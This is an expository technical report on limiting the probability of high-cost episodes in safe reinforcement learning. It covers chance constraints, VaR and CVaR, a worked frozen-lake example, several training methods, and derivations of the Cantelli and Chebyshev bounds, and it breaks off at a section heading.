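# Limiting the probability of high-cost episodes in reinforcement learning with Cantelli and Chebyshev bounds

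## Average cost and the probability of a costly episode

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and returns a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Often the policy gives a probability for each action, and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state or a time limit. The usual goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over an episode.

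When some outcomes are dangerous, designers define a cost that measures harm at each step, separately from reward. The episode cost, C, is the sum of these costs over an episode. Most safe reinforcement learning methods limit the average of C. An agent can meet this limit and still have a few episodes whose cost is many times higher, so other methods limit the probability of a high-cost episode. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) does this with Cantelli's inequality, which bounds that probability using only the mean and variance of C.

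In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) raised two objections to folding the cost into the reward as a large penalty. They considered a chemical plant that may explode if its temperature or pressure passes some threshold, where the reward is the plant's yield. They thought it inappropriate to measure an explosion in the same units as yield when lives are at stake. They also objected that although a heavy penalty will generally teach the agent to avoid explosions, the designer doesn't know how probable an explosion still is and can't directly cap that probability.

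### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model that keeps the two numbers apart is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward, and one or more costs with a limit on each. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever path led there. With a single cost and a cost limit ℓ, the usual problem is to find the policy that maximises expected total reward subject to

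E[C] ≤ ℓ.

An expected-cost constraint limits the average total cost of an episode. In Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. A running robot incurs a cost of 1 on each step where it exceeds a speed threshold, so a limit of 25 allows an average of 25 such steps per episode.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give an example of a policy that meets its budget on average but far exceeds it in some episodes. The policy has cost 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and cost 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, which is within the budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget. They also found high-cost tails in policies from standard training algorithms. A method that penalises only the gap between mean cost and budget cannot correct this, because it applies the same penalty to all policies with the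 same mean cost, regardless of how their costs are distributed across episodes.

### Putting a limit on the tail

Write p for the violation probability, the chance that an episode's cost exceeds the limit: p = P(C > ℓ). The designer chooses a violation threshold ε, say 0.05, and requires

P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε.

This is a chance constraint. The same requirement can be expressed using value-at-risk (VaR), a measure from finance defined here as the smallest cost level that episodes exceed with probability at most ε. Raising the level never increases the probability of exceeding it, so ℓ satisfies the chance constraint exactly when VaR ≤ ℓ.

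Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst fraction ε of episodes. One formula for it is

CVaR = min over η of { η + E[max(0, C − η)] / ε },

in which η is a trial cost level and the second term is the expected overshoot above it, scaled up to the size of the tail. VaR is a value of η that attains the minimum. Because CVaR is never below VaR, a policy with CVaR ≤ ℓ also meets the chance constraint.

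The 90/10 policy shows how much VaR and CVaR can differ. With ε = 0.05, both equal 100. With ε = 0.10, CVaR is still 100, but VaR is 0 because exactly one episode in ten has a cost above zero, so the policy satisfies the chance constraint. If the ten bad episodes cost 250 each instead, the mean rises to 25, which is still within budget, and CVaR rises to 250. VaR stays at 0 and the policy still satisfies the chance constraint, which limits how often the cost exceeds ℓ but not by how much.

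Whether the size of an overshoot matters depends on the harm. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, regard VaR as most useful when there is a well-defined failure, such as a robot hitting an obstacle. Tangri and Calliess mention margin calls in finance and the destruction of a robot's components. In such cases, crossing the threshold is itself the failure, and an overshoot of 1 may be about as bad as an overshoot of 50. For investment portfolios, where a rare loss may be of any size, Chow and colleagues favour CVaR.

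Papers use different conventions, and confusing them can cause errors of a factor of ten or more. In Chow and colleagues' definition of VaR, α is the confidence level, so α = 0.95 corresponds to ε = 0.05, while Tetteh and Fleming use α for the tail probability itself. Chow and colleagues also state their chance constraint with "at least" instead of "more than", which matters when costs take discrete values. Some theoretical work discounts later costs, giving them less weight. Chow and colleagues don't discount costs in their chance constraint, arguing that in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one. In this report, C is the undiscounted sum of costs.

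### A choice between ice and snow

Tangri and Calliess test their method in environments that include a simulated frozen lake, where each visit to an icy tile costs 1. A similar lake with slightly more varied costs makes it easy to calculate how a limit on the mean differs from a limit on the tail. In this version, a snow tile always costs 2. An ice tile costs 0.5, plus another 10 if the agent slips, which happens with probability 0.1. The cost limit is ℓ = 15 and the violation threshold is ε = 0.05. The agent must cross five tiles, by a route that is either all ice or all snow.

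An ice tile costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.5 on average, so the ice route averages 7.5 against 10 for snow. With k slips the ice route costs 2.5 + 10k. One slip gives 12.5, which is within the limit, and two give 22.5, which is not. The violation probability is therefore the probability of two or more slips in five tiles:

p = 1 − 0.9⁵ − 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.081.

| Route | Mean cost | P(C > 15) | VaR at ε = 0.05 | CVaR at ε = 0.05 |
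|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five ice tiles | 7.5 | 8.1% | 22.5 | 24.3 |
| Five snow tiles | 10 | 0% | 10 | 10 |

A designer who compares mean costs will choose ice, at 7.5, over snow, at 10, but the 5% limit requires snow. Tightening the budget on expected cost cannot exclude the risky ice route while still allowing snow, because any budget below 7.5 is also below 10.

(The "at least" convention would matter on this lake too. If the limit were 12.5 exactly, ice would cost more than the limit in 8.1% of episodes and at least the limit in 41%.)

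### What the change of constraint breaks

The expected-cost constraint is still used despite its known weakness, partly because it is easy to compute with. Expected cost depends on a policy only through the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. These expected counts form the policy's occupancy measure. E[C] is the sum of the counts, each multiplied by the average cost of that state and action, so it is linear in the occupancy measure. Lu and Yi (2026) point out in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that a CMDP with known transition probabilities is therefore a linear programme, which standard solvers handle well.

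A violation probability has no such form, because it depends on how costs combine within an episode. Suppose the agent on the lake can choose between ice and snow at every tile. One policy tosses a fair coin at the start and keeps to that route, while another tosses the coin again at each tile. Both visit 2.5 ice tiles and 2.5 snow tiles on average, and both have a mean cost of 8.75, but the first exceeds 15 in 4.1% of episodes and the second in 17.0%. The second does so more often because a single slip can push a mixed route over 15: three ice tiles and two snow tiles cost 5.5 before any slip and 15.5 after one. Only the first policy meets the 5% limit, but no calculation from average visits can distinguish the two.

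The set of acceptable policies is generally not convex, meaning that a point on the straight line between two members may fall outside the set. In the same example, relaxing the threshold to ε = 0.10 makes both pure routes acceptable, at 8.1% and 0%, but the policy halfway between them, which takes ice with probability one half at each tile, fails at 17.0%. An algorithm that improves its policy in small steps may therefore have no acceptable path from one good region to another, and Chow and colleagues prove convergence only to locally optimal policies. Xu and Mannor (2011) showed in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes* that solving the chance-constrained problem exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description. They also gave a pseudo-polynomial algorithm, whose running time grows with the size of the numbers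 involved, making it practical when those numbers are small.

A designer also cannot divide the limit into a separate limit for each step, because VaR does not add across steps as the mean does. The average cost is 1.5 for one ice tile and 3 for two. At ε = 0.10, however, the VaR is 0.5 for one tile and 11 for two, because the chance of at least one slip has risen to 19%.

The agent also needs to know the cost it has already incurred, because the right action on a tile can depend on it. Suppose the agent starts on ice. If it does not slip, its cost so far is 0.5, and it can finish on four snow tiles for a total of 8.5 with no risk. If it slips, its cost is already 10.5, and four snow tiles always take it to 18.5, which is over the cost limit. Four more ice tiles keep it within the limit unless it slips again, which happens in 34% of cases. Three ice tiles and one snow tile reduce this to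 27%. A policy that switches to snow after a safe first step and stays on ice after a slip has p = 3.4% and a mean cost of 9.3, so it meets the 5% limit at a lower mean cost than the snow route.

Adding one number to the state makes the process Markov again, though it also creates many more states. Chow and colleagues add the cost accumulated so far, while Lu and Yi add the remaining budget. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) does the same for rewards, adding the part of the target still to be earned.

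Even with the enlarged state, the policy passes the 5% test only when measured from the start of the episode, where its probability of exceeding the limit is 3.4%. In the tenth of episodes that begin with a slip, that probability rises to 34%, and the policy is acceptable only because those episodes are rare. If the 5% test were applied after a slip, no policy could pass it.

### What the probability averages over

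The starting state, the environment's transitions and the policy's sampling of actions all make an episode random. The violation probability p averages over all three, so changing any one of them changes p. Tetteh and Fleming draw a new layout of hazards for every test episode and have the trained policy take its mean action instead of sampling one. Their measurements therefore describe a deterministic policy, whose cost distribution may have a different tail from that of the original randomised policy.

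Averaging over starting states can hide a concentrated risk, just as averaging over costs can. If one layout in 25 is so cluttered that the agent always exceeds ℓ there, and the agent never exceeds ℓ elsewhere, then p is 4%. The policy meets a 5% limit, even though anyone who saw the cluttered layout could predict that the agent would exceed ℓ. Geibel and Wysotzki used a stricter requirement that limits the risk from each state the agent might start in. Chow and colleagues assume a single fixed starting state for simplicity, so the problem doesn't arise.

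The probability is also specific to one environment. If the agent slipped with probability 0.15 on real ice, rather than the simulator's 0.10, the mean cost of the ice route would rise by a third, from 7.5 to 10, and its violation probability would roughly double, from 8.1% to 16.5%.

### From chance-constrained programming to reinforcement learning

The idea of permitting violations at a stated rate comes from operations research. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959), an early statement of the idea, applies it to planning over time under uncertainty and gives an industrial example. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) gives conditions under which a planner can replace such a problem with one that contains no random quantities. Work on constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) developed mainly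 around expected costs. Recent papers still cite Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) for the CMDP. Routledge describes the book as treating a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. The book makes much use of occupancy measures and linear programming.

Geibel and Wysotzki brought to reinforcement learning a limit on the probability of entering an "error state", which ends the episode. They defined a cost signal that is 1 when the agent enters such a state and 0 otherwise. The expected sum of that signal is the probability of failure, so a limit on this probability is an ordinary expected-cost constraint. They tested the method on a tank that feeds a distillation column. Earlier work had solved this problem with chance constraints, assuming linear dynamics and Gaussian inputs. Their learning algorithm needed neither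 assumption, but it was a heuristic, and they could not guarantee convergence with the function approximation that continuous states require.

An error state occurs at a single moment, whereas a limit on C applies to a total that accumulates over the episode. Chow and colleagues studied both chance constraints and CVaR constraints on cumulative cost. They observed that the large literature on risk in Markov decision processes had mostly put risk in the objective and rarely treated it as a constraint. Their algorithms learn from sampled episodes and adjust a penalty on violations along with the policy. They tested the algorithms on an optimal stopping problem and on choosing online advertisements.

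## Enforcing the limit by counting violations, averaging the worst episodes or tracking the remaining budget

The most direct way to enforce a chance constraint is to count the episodes that break the limit. Define a signal, written 1{C > ℓ}, that equals 1 when an episode's cost exceeds ℓ and 0 otherwise. Its mean is the violation probability, so the chance constraint becomes

E[1{C > ℓ}] ≤ ε.

This indicator constraint is an expected-cost constraint with budget ε, like Geibel and Wysotzki's limit on error states, except that the indicator depends on the episode's total cost rather than on a single time step.

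### Counting violations

The indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at ℓ, which looks like trouble for an algorithm that follows gradients. But a change in the policy's parameters θ alters how probable each episode is, and leaves the cost of any given episode alone. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on θ. The gradient of the violation probability is therefore

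∇p = E[ 1{C > ℓ} · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. An algorithm can estimate this by running episodes and averaging the sum over them, with zero for every episode that stayed within the limit. It needs no model of the environment.

Chow and colleagues combine this gradient with a penalty weight w, known as a Lagrange multiplier, which changes during training. Their problem minimises an expected cost, but the steps are the same for maximising reward:

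1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy.
2. Score each episode as its reward, minus w if its cost exceeded ℓ, and adjust θ to make high-scoring episodes more probable.
3. Raise w if more than a fraction ε of the episodes exceeded ℓ, and lower it, though never below zero, if fewer did.

The weight w changes more slowly than the policy, so the policy nearly settles before w changes much. The designer sets a ceiling on w. If w settles at the ceiling, the algorithm doubles the ceiling and starts another round. Chow and colleagues' proof of convergence to a locally optimal policy assumes that episodes have bounded length, that action probabilities vary smoothly with θ, and that at least one policy has a violation probability strictly below ε.

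A policy is locally optimal if no small change to it earns more reward while staying within the limit. Suppose that ice earns more reward than snow on the frozen lake. At ε = 0.10, always taking ice and always taking snow are both acceptable, but an even mixture is not. An algorithm that starts from all snow and gradually takes more ice has to stop at about 21% ice, because the violation probability is above 10% between about 21% and 85% ice. It therefore never reaches the all-ice policy, which earns more.

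Whole-episode updates are noisy when episodes are long, so Chow and colleagues also give an actor-critic version. The critic learns to estimate the score still to come from each state, and the actor, which is the policy, learns from the errors in that estimate. The state includes the remaining budget, and if the budget has run out when the episode ends, the agent receives a final penalty of w. Convergence requires the critic's error to shrink to zero, which is a strong condition for a critic that can only approximate the true values.

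They tested both versions on a purchasing problem. At each of up to 20 steps a buyer either accepts the current price or waits, and the price then doubles or halves at random. The limit on total cost was 3, with ε = 0.05.

| Training method | Mean cost | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, no risk constraint | 1.177 | 4.005 | 4.464 |
| Policy gradient, chance constraint | 1.994 | 2.000 | 2.058 |
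| Policy gradient, CVaR constraint | 1.997 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Actor-critic, no risk constraint | 1.113 | 3.220 | 3.331 |
| Actor-critic, chance constraint | 1.817 | 2.300 | 4.006 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint | 1.343 | 1.290 | 2.208 |

Both chance-constrained policies brought VaR below 3. The actor-critic one still has a CVaR of 4.006, so its worst episodes average well over the limit, which a chance constraint permits. The policy in the last row has a CVaR below 3, so it also satisfies the chance constraint, and its mean cost of 1.343 is lower than that of either policy trained on that constraint. So neither run of the indicator method found the best policy for the chance-constrained problem.

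The signal is also sparse when violations are rare, since most episodes then contribute nothing to the estimate of ∇p. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) found that a yes-or-no safety signal tended to stall learning when they trained robots, possibly because the signal was sparse. Counting violations is most practical when the size of an overshoot doesn't matter and training episodes exceed the limit often enough to learn from.

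### Averaging the worst episodes

A CVaR constraint replaces the yes-or-no signal with a graded one. CVaR is a minimum over trial cost levels η, so to show that CVaR ≤ ℓ it is enough to find one η for which

η + E[max(0, C − η)] / ε ≤ ℓ.

VaR can't exceed CVaR, so any policy that meets the stricter CVaR constraint also meets the chance constraint. The CVaR constraint is therefore called a safe approximation of the chance constraint.

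A CVaR constraint can be much stricter than the chance constraint. The all-ice route on the lake satisfies the chance constraint for any ε of at least 0.081, but its CVaR falls to the limit of 15 only when ε reaches about 0.36. The worst episodes cost 22.5 or more, so the average must include many episodes that cost 12.5 before it falls to the limit.

Chow and colleagues' CVaR algorithm learns η alongside the policy and w. It raises η when more than a fraction ε of the episodes cost at least η, and lowers it when fewer do, so η tracks VaR. Each episode then incurs a penalty of w · max(0, C − η)/ε, and w rises or falls with the gap between the estimated CVaR and ℓ. The algorithm updates η fastest and w slowest, and again converges to a locally optimal policy.

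Later methods put CVaR into newer training algorithms. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value at Risk*, Ying, Zhou and colleagues combined it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that discourages large changes to the policy in one update. Their method, CPPO, aims to make policies robust to disturbances in their observations or in the environment's transitions. They show that the performance a policy loses depends on the size of the disturbance and on how much the value function, the expected future reward, differs between states, so they use CVaR to constrain those values. A designer with a separate safety cost C would have to apply the CVaR constraint to C instead.

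CVaR-CPO, by Zhang and colleagues, estimates CVaR by learning an auxiliary variable, as Chow and colleagues do with η, and adjusts a multiplier together with the policy. Kim, Cho and colleagues, in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, point out that both methods guarantee only local convergence. To reach a global optimum, they propose choosing η separately from the policy. Once η is fixed, the constraint applies to the mean of a fixed function of total cost, and if the state includes the accumulated cost, a policy-gradient method can find the best policy for that η. The algorithm trains policies for many values of η and keeps a probability distribution over η, which it shifts towards the values whose policies earn the most reward within the limit.

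The method of Kim and colleagues covers the wider class of spectral risk measures, which average over all episodes and give more weight to those with higher costs. Their proof applies to tabular problems, in which the states (including the accumulated cost) and actions are few enough to list in a table, and it assumes that at least one policy meets the constraint with some margin. Under these conditions the method finds the best policy that meets the CVaR constraint, but at ε = 0.10 that constraint would still rule out the all-ice route.

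### Taking a quantile of simulated episodes

A designer with a fast simulator can constrain VaR itself by running N episodes, sorting their costs from lowest to highest, and requiring the cost at position (1 − ε)N, rounded up, to be at most ℓ. With 100 episodes and ε = 0.05, this is the 95th cost. It is at most ℓ exactly when no more than five of the 100 episodes exceed ℓ, so on any one batch this test passes and fails the same policies as counting violations. When a policy fails, however, the gap between the 95th cost and ℓ shows how far that cost has to fall, whereas a count of eight violations is consistent with a gap of 1 or 1,000.

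Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use such quantiles to plan spacecraft trajectories. A conventional optimiser first computes a trajectory assuming no disturbances. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to correct this trajectory. At each decision point, the policy outputs an adjustment to the planned control and a matrix of feedback gains, which determine how strongly the spacecraft reacts to each deviation from its path. The simulator applies these outputs to a set of sampled trajectories, and training penalises the policy when an upper quantile of a quantity such as control effort or miss distance exceeds its limit.

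The method needs only samples of the uncertainty, so it can handle bounded or skewed disturbances without a new derivation. Chaudhary and colleagues trained and tested it on an Earth–Mars transfer, first under Gaussian uncertainty, where its upper-tail fuel use was competitive with that of an established robust optimiser, and then under bounded uniform uncertainty. They also applied it to a rocket landing with atmospheric drag. They describe the guarantee as empirical because it depends on the accuracy of the simulator and the assumed disturbances, and on the number of samples. The policy's input summarises the set of trajectories by their mean and covariance, so the policy cannot distinguish sets with the same mean and covariance but different tails, although the penalties used in training do depend on the tails.

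When costs take only a few values, a quantile can stay constant while the violation probability falls. The all-ice route has a VaR of 22.5 at ε = 0.05. If the chance of slipping on a tile fell gradually from 10% to just under 7.7%, the violation probability would fall from 8.1% to 5%, but VaR would stay at 22.5 until the end and then drop to 12.5. Quantile penalties work better for costs that vary continuously, such as fuel.

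### Computing the violation probability from the remaining budget

Counting, averaging and sorting all estimate a tail from sampled episodes. If the transition probabilities are known and the problem is small, the violation probability can come from a direct calculation. Let b be the budget still unspent and let q(s, b, h) be the probability that the agent overspends by the end of the episode, given that it is in state s at step h. For a policy that takes action a there, at cost c(s, a),

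q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b − c(s, a), h + 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. At the end of the episode q is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise. This is a Bellman recursion, which works backward from the last step to the first.

On the lake, the recursion reproduces the 27% risk of an agent that slips on its first tile and then takes three ice tiles and one snow tile. If the agent reaches the snow tile without another slip, its risk is zero, because it has 3 left in its budget and snow has a cost of 2. At the last ice tile, the risk is 10%, the chance of a slip there. At the second of the three ice tiles, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 19%, and at the first of the three, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 27%.

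Lu and Yi build a learning method on this recursion for the case where the transition probabilities are unknown. They call the resulting bound on the violation probability a Bellman distributional certificate. Because b can take endless values, they divide it into a grid, rounding the starting budget down and every cost up. An episode that breaks the real limit then always breaks the rounded one, so rounding can only overstate the risk. (They discount later costs and let episodes run forever, so they also cut the calculation off at a finite time and reserve a little of the budget for what comes after.)

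The width of the grid affects the computed violation probability. With a width of 1, the all-ice route keeps its probability of 8.1%. With a width of 2, the budget of 15 becomes seven units, each safe ice tile uses one unit, and each slip uses six. A single slip then breaks the limit, so the computed probability rises to 41%.

To learn the transitions, the method draws the same number of next states from a simulator for every state-action pair. It builds a confidence set around each pair's observed frequencies, containing every distribution close enough to them to be plausible. At each step of the recursion, it uses whichever distribution in the confidence set makes q largest. If every confidence set contains the true distribution, the result is an upper bound on the violation probability.

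The main statistical gain comes from reusing these confidence sets. A designer who estimates p separately for thousands of policies and picks the most rewarding one that passes will tend to get a policy that passed by luck. The usual remedy is to correct for the number of policies compared, which can be exponentially large. Lu and Yi's sets describe the environment, so the same samples can be used for every policy, time step and budget level, even if the policy is chosen after looking at the data. The planner selects the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose upper bound is safely below ε, and returns "unresolved" if there are none.

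Write |S| and |A| for the numbers of states and actions, γ for the discount factor, κ for the acceptable loss of reward and ρ for a safety margin. Up to logarithmic factors and constants, the number of samples the method needs is

|S||A| · [ 1/((1 − γ)³κ²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ].

With high probability the returned policy then meets the original chance constraint. Its reward is within κ, plus any planner error, of that of the best policy whose rounded violation probability is at least ρ below ε. The κ term is the number of samples usually needed to learn to earn reward. The ρ term is the number needed to certify safety close to the boundary, and halving ρ quadruples it. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.01 it comes to a million samples for each state and action, before constants. Lu and Yi also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no method with access to the same kind of simulator can do better on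 every such problem, apart from logarithmic factors. In terms of samples, a chance constraint is not much harder to learn than an expected-cost constraint, though it is harder to optimise.

The theorem assumes that a planner exists to do the optimisation. Lu and Yi show that this is a large assumption by a reduction from the knapsack problem, in which one chooses items of the greatest total value without exceeding a weight limit. In the reduction, each state offers one item, whose value is the reward for taking it and whose weight is the cost. Finding the best policy within the cost limit is then the same as finding the best way to pack the knapsack, which is NP-hard even though nothing is random. The theorem also covers only deterministic policies and requires each action to lead to a small, bounded number of possible next states.

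They tested the method on a battery in a simulated 14-bus power network, with a 15% limit on the probability that accumulated line overloads exceed a threshold. With 1,500 samples per state and action, the method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best policy in all 60. They compared it with a method that limits expected cost to ε times the threshold, which by Markov's inequality is strict enough to imply the chance constraint. That method returned no policy at any tested sample size up to 10,000. Even with perfect knowledge, its best reward was 4.455, about 0.2% below the 4.464 achievable under the chance constraint. In this network, the stricter constraint mainly increased the number of samples needed and barely reduced the best achievable reward.

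For larger problems, Lu and Yi give a policy-gradient version that learns from episodes without estimating transitions. The policy takes the remaining budget as an input. The method counts violations of the rounded limit and tests the final policy on fresh episodes before accepting it. Its optimisation guarantee is weaker, because it ensures only an approximate stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer help much.

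Sauté RL, a 2022 method by Sootla and colleagues, also enlarges the state but aims for almost-sure safety, meaning that the probability of breaking the limit is zero. This suits a limit that the agent must never exceed and that some policy can always respect. On the lake, only the all-snow route meets this constraint. The constraint rules out the lower-cost policy that starts on ice and adapts to what happens, because it occasionally breaks the limit.

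### Limiting the chance of ever entering an unsafe state

A designer may want a robot to avoid collisions throughout an episode with probability at least 1 − ε, which is a chance constraint on ever entering an unsafe state rather than on total cost. It is equivalent to giving each unsafe step a cost of 1 and setting ℓ = 0. Conversely, a limit on total cost becomes a limit on entering unsafe states if the state includes the remaining budget and every state with an overspent budget counts as unsafe. But a designer who confuses the two limits can get a very different policy, because a budget of 25 unsafe steps permits 25 collisions.

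Mestres and colleagues train robots under the never-enter form. Having found that the direct yes-or-no signal stalled learning, they use a cost paid at every step. For an episode of T steps, that cost is

1{state is unsafe} − ε/T,

and they require its expected sum to be at most zero. The expected number of unsafe steps is then at most ε. Since the probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of them, that probability is at most ε too. This is the union bound. It turns a chance constraint into an ordinary expected-cost constraint, which existing algorithms can handle. In practice they use a smoothed version that also rewards the robot for keeping away from the boundary of the safe region.

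The union bound makes the constraint too conservative whenever unsafe steps come in runs. The humanoid robot acts 50 times a second in ten-second episodes, so an episode has 500 steps. Suppose ε = 0.05 and a robot that loses its balance stays in the unsafe region for 50 steps on average. The constraint allows an expected 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, so it permits a loss of balance in only one episode in 1,000, which is fifty times stricter than the designer asked for. The union bound is exact if each unsafe episode contains just one unsafe step, such as when a collision ends the episode.

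Discounting works in the opposite direction, since it gives late unsafe steps less weight than early ones. By a formula that Mestres and colleagues derive, a discount factor of 0.999 over 500 steps loosens the guaranteed limit from 5% to about 6.5%, and a factor of 0.99 loosens it to roughly 150%, which guarantees nothing. They found that discounting still improved performance in practice, and they give a tighter per-step allowance that restores the exact guarantee.

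At each update, the training algorithm picks the direction closest to the one that would improve reward fastest, among those that keep a safe policy safe or make an unsafe one safer. In theory, violations throughout training stay, with high probability, within an error that depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of episodes per update. The experiments did not meet the theory's requirements on episode numbers and step sizes. In simulation, a humanoid trained this way to walk broke its safety limits (on posture, height and balance) far less often than one trained with plain PPO, and eventually earned comparable reward. On a squatting task, PPO with a fixed safety penalty did about as well once the penalty had the right weight, but that weight varied greatly between tasks and there was no clear way to choose it in advance. The trained policies also ran on a physical humanoid and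 a small drone without further training, and the drone dodged obstacles moving towards it while staying inside its arena.

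## Bounding the probability from the mean and variance

The union bound limits a probability using only a mean. A designer who also knows the variance of the episode cost can limit the probability that the cost exceeds ℓ, whatever the shape of its distribution. Write μ for the mean of C and σ for its standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Cantelli's inequality states that, for any λ > 0,

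P(C ≥ μ + λ) ≤ σ² / (σ² + λ²).

On the frozen lake, the all-ice route has a mean cost of 7.5 and a variance of 45. A slip costs 10 and happens with probability 0.1, so each of the five tiles adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 to the variance. The limit of 15 is 7.5 above the mean, so the probability that an episode reaches it is at most 45/(45 + 7.5²) = 44.4%, while the true probability is 8.1%.

### Proving the inequality

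If Y ≥ a > 0, then Y²/a² is at least 1, and otherwise it is at least 0. Its average is therefore at least the probability that Y ≥ a:

P(Y ≥ a) ≤ E[Y²] / a².

Setting Y = |C − μ| and a = λ gives Chebyshev's inequality, P(|C − μ| ≥ λ) ≤ σ²/λ². It bounds the probability of deviations in both directions, including episodes with unusually low cost.

Cantelli's inequality covers only the expensive side. To prove it, add a constant u ≥ 0 to C − μ before squaring. The cost is at least λ above its mean exactly when C − μ + u ≥ λ + u, so

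P(C − μ ≥ λ) ≤ E[(C − μ + u)²] / (λ + u)² = (σ² + u²) / (λ + u)².

The numerator has no cross term because C − μ has mean zero. Every u gives a valid bound, and u = σ²/λ gives the smallest, which simplifies to σ²/(σ² + λ²). *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) gives a one-line version of this proof with the best u already substituted. The paper credits the two-sided result to Bienaymé (1853) and Chebyshev (1867), and the one-sided result to Cantelli (1928). Many papers call Cantelli's result the one-sided Chebyshev inequality.

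### Turning the bound into a constraint

To guarantee a violation probability of at most ε, set λ = ℓ − μ and require the bound itself to be at most ε. Multiplying out gives

(1 − ε)σ² ≤ ε(ℓ − μ)².

If the mean is no higher than ℓ, taking square roots gives the Cantelli constraint:

μ + kσ ≤ ℓ, where k = √((1 − ε)/ε).

The mean cost must lie at least k standard deviations below the limit. Any policy that meets this condition also meets the chance constraint, so the condition is a safe approximation of the constraint.

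*Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026, first version) uses the squared form of the constraint, (1/ε − 1)σ² − (ℓ − μ)² ≤ 0. This form needs a separate check that μ is below ℓ, because otherwise a policy with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 1 would satisfy the constraint for a limit of 15.

For the all-ice route at ε = 0.05, μ + kσ is 7.5 + 4.36 × 6.71 = 36.7, so the route fails for any limit below 36.7. The snow route always costs 10, so its variance is zero and it passes for any limit of 10 or more.

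### A policy that attains the bound

No smaller bound can be proved from the mean and variance alone. Suppose a policy costs 15 in 44.4% of episodes and 1.5 in the other 55.6%. Its mean is 7.5 and its variance is 45, the same as on the all-ice route. The two policies can't be told apart by mean and variance, so any valid bound that uses only those two numbers must put the probability of reaching 15 at 44.4% or more for both.

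In general, the worst case costs μ + λ with probability σ²/(σ² + λ²) and μ − σ²/λ otherwise. Ion and colleagues show that it is the only distribution that attains the bound. (A chance constraint counts only costs above ℓ, but moving the upper cost slightly past ℓ brings the violation probability as close to the bound as one likes.)

Any policy with just two possible costs attains this worst case at the higher cost. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, the policy costs 0 in 90% of episodes and 100 in 10%. The mean cost is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, so a cost of 100 is three standard deviations above the mean. Cantelli's bound on the probability of a cost of at least 100 is 1/(1 + 3²) = 10%, which is the true probability. A robot that either finishes cleanly or has one kind of accident would have a cost distribution much like this.

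### How far the mean must be below the limit

The multiplier k depends only on ε and on what the designer assumes about the distribution.

| Assumption | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, two-sided (Chebyshev) | 3.16 | 4.47 | 7.07 | 10 |
| None, one-sided (Cantelli) | 3 | 4.36 | 7 | 9.95 |
| One peak (Vysochanskii–Petunin) | 1.86 | 2.81 | 4.61 | 6.59 |
| Gaussian | 1.28 | 1.64 | 2.05 | 2.33 |

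Chebyshev's multiplier is 1/√ε, and Cantelli's is smaller by a factor of √(1 − ε), so at ε = 0.01 Cantelli's inequality reduces the required margin by only half a percent. The difference is larger when the limit is close to the mean. For a limit one standard deviation above the mean, Chebyshev's bound is 100%, which is uninformative, while Cantelli's is 50%.

The gap between assuming nothing about the shape of the cost distribution and assuming it is Gaussian is much wider, and it grows as ε shrinks. With ℓ = 100, ε = 0.05 and a mean cost of 50, the Cantelli constraint allows a standard deviation of at most 11.5, while a Gaussian model allows 30.4.

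A similar gap appears in bank regulation. Under the Basel rules, a bank that calculates its own VaR must multiply its average VaR by at least 3 to set its capital requirement. *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications* (Mercadier and Strobel, 2021) recounts an argument by Barrieu and Scandolo that a multiplier of this size turns a VaR computed from a Gaussian into one that holds for any distribution with the same variance. Cantelli's multiplier is 2.65 times the Gaussian one at ε = 0.05 and 4.28 times at ε = 0.01.

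### Assuming a single peak

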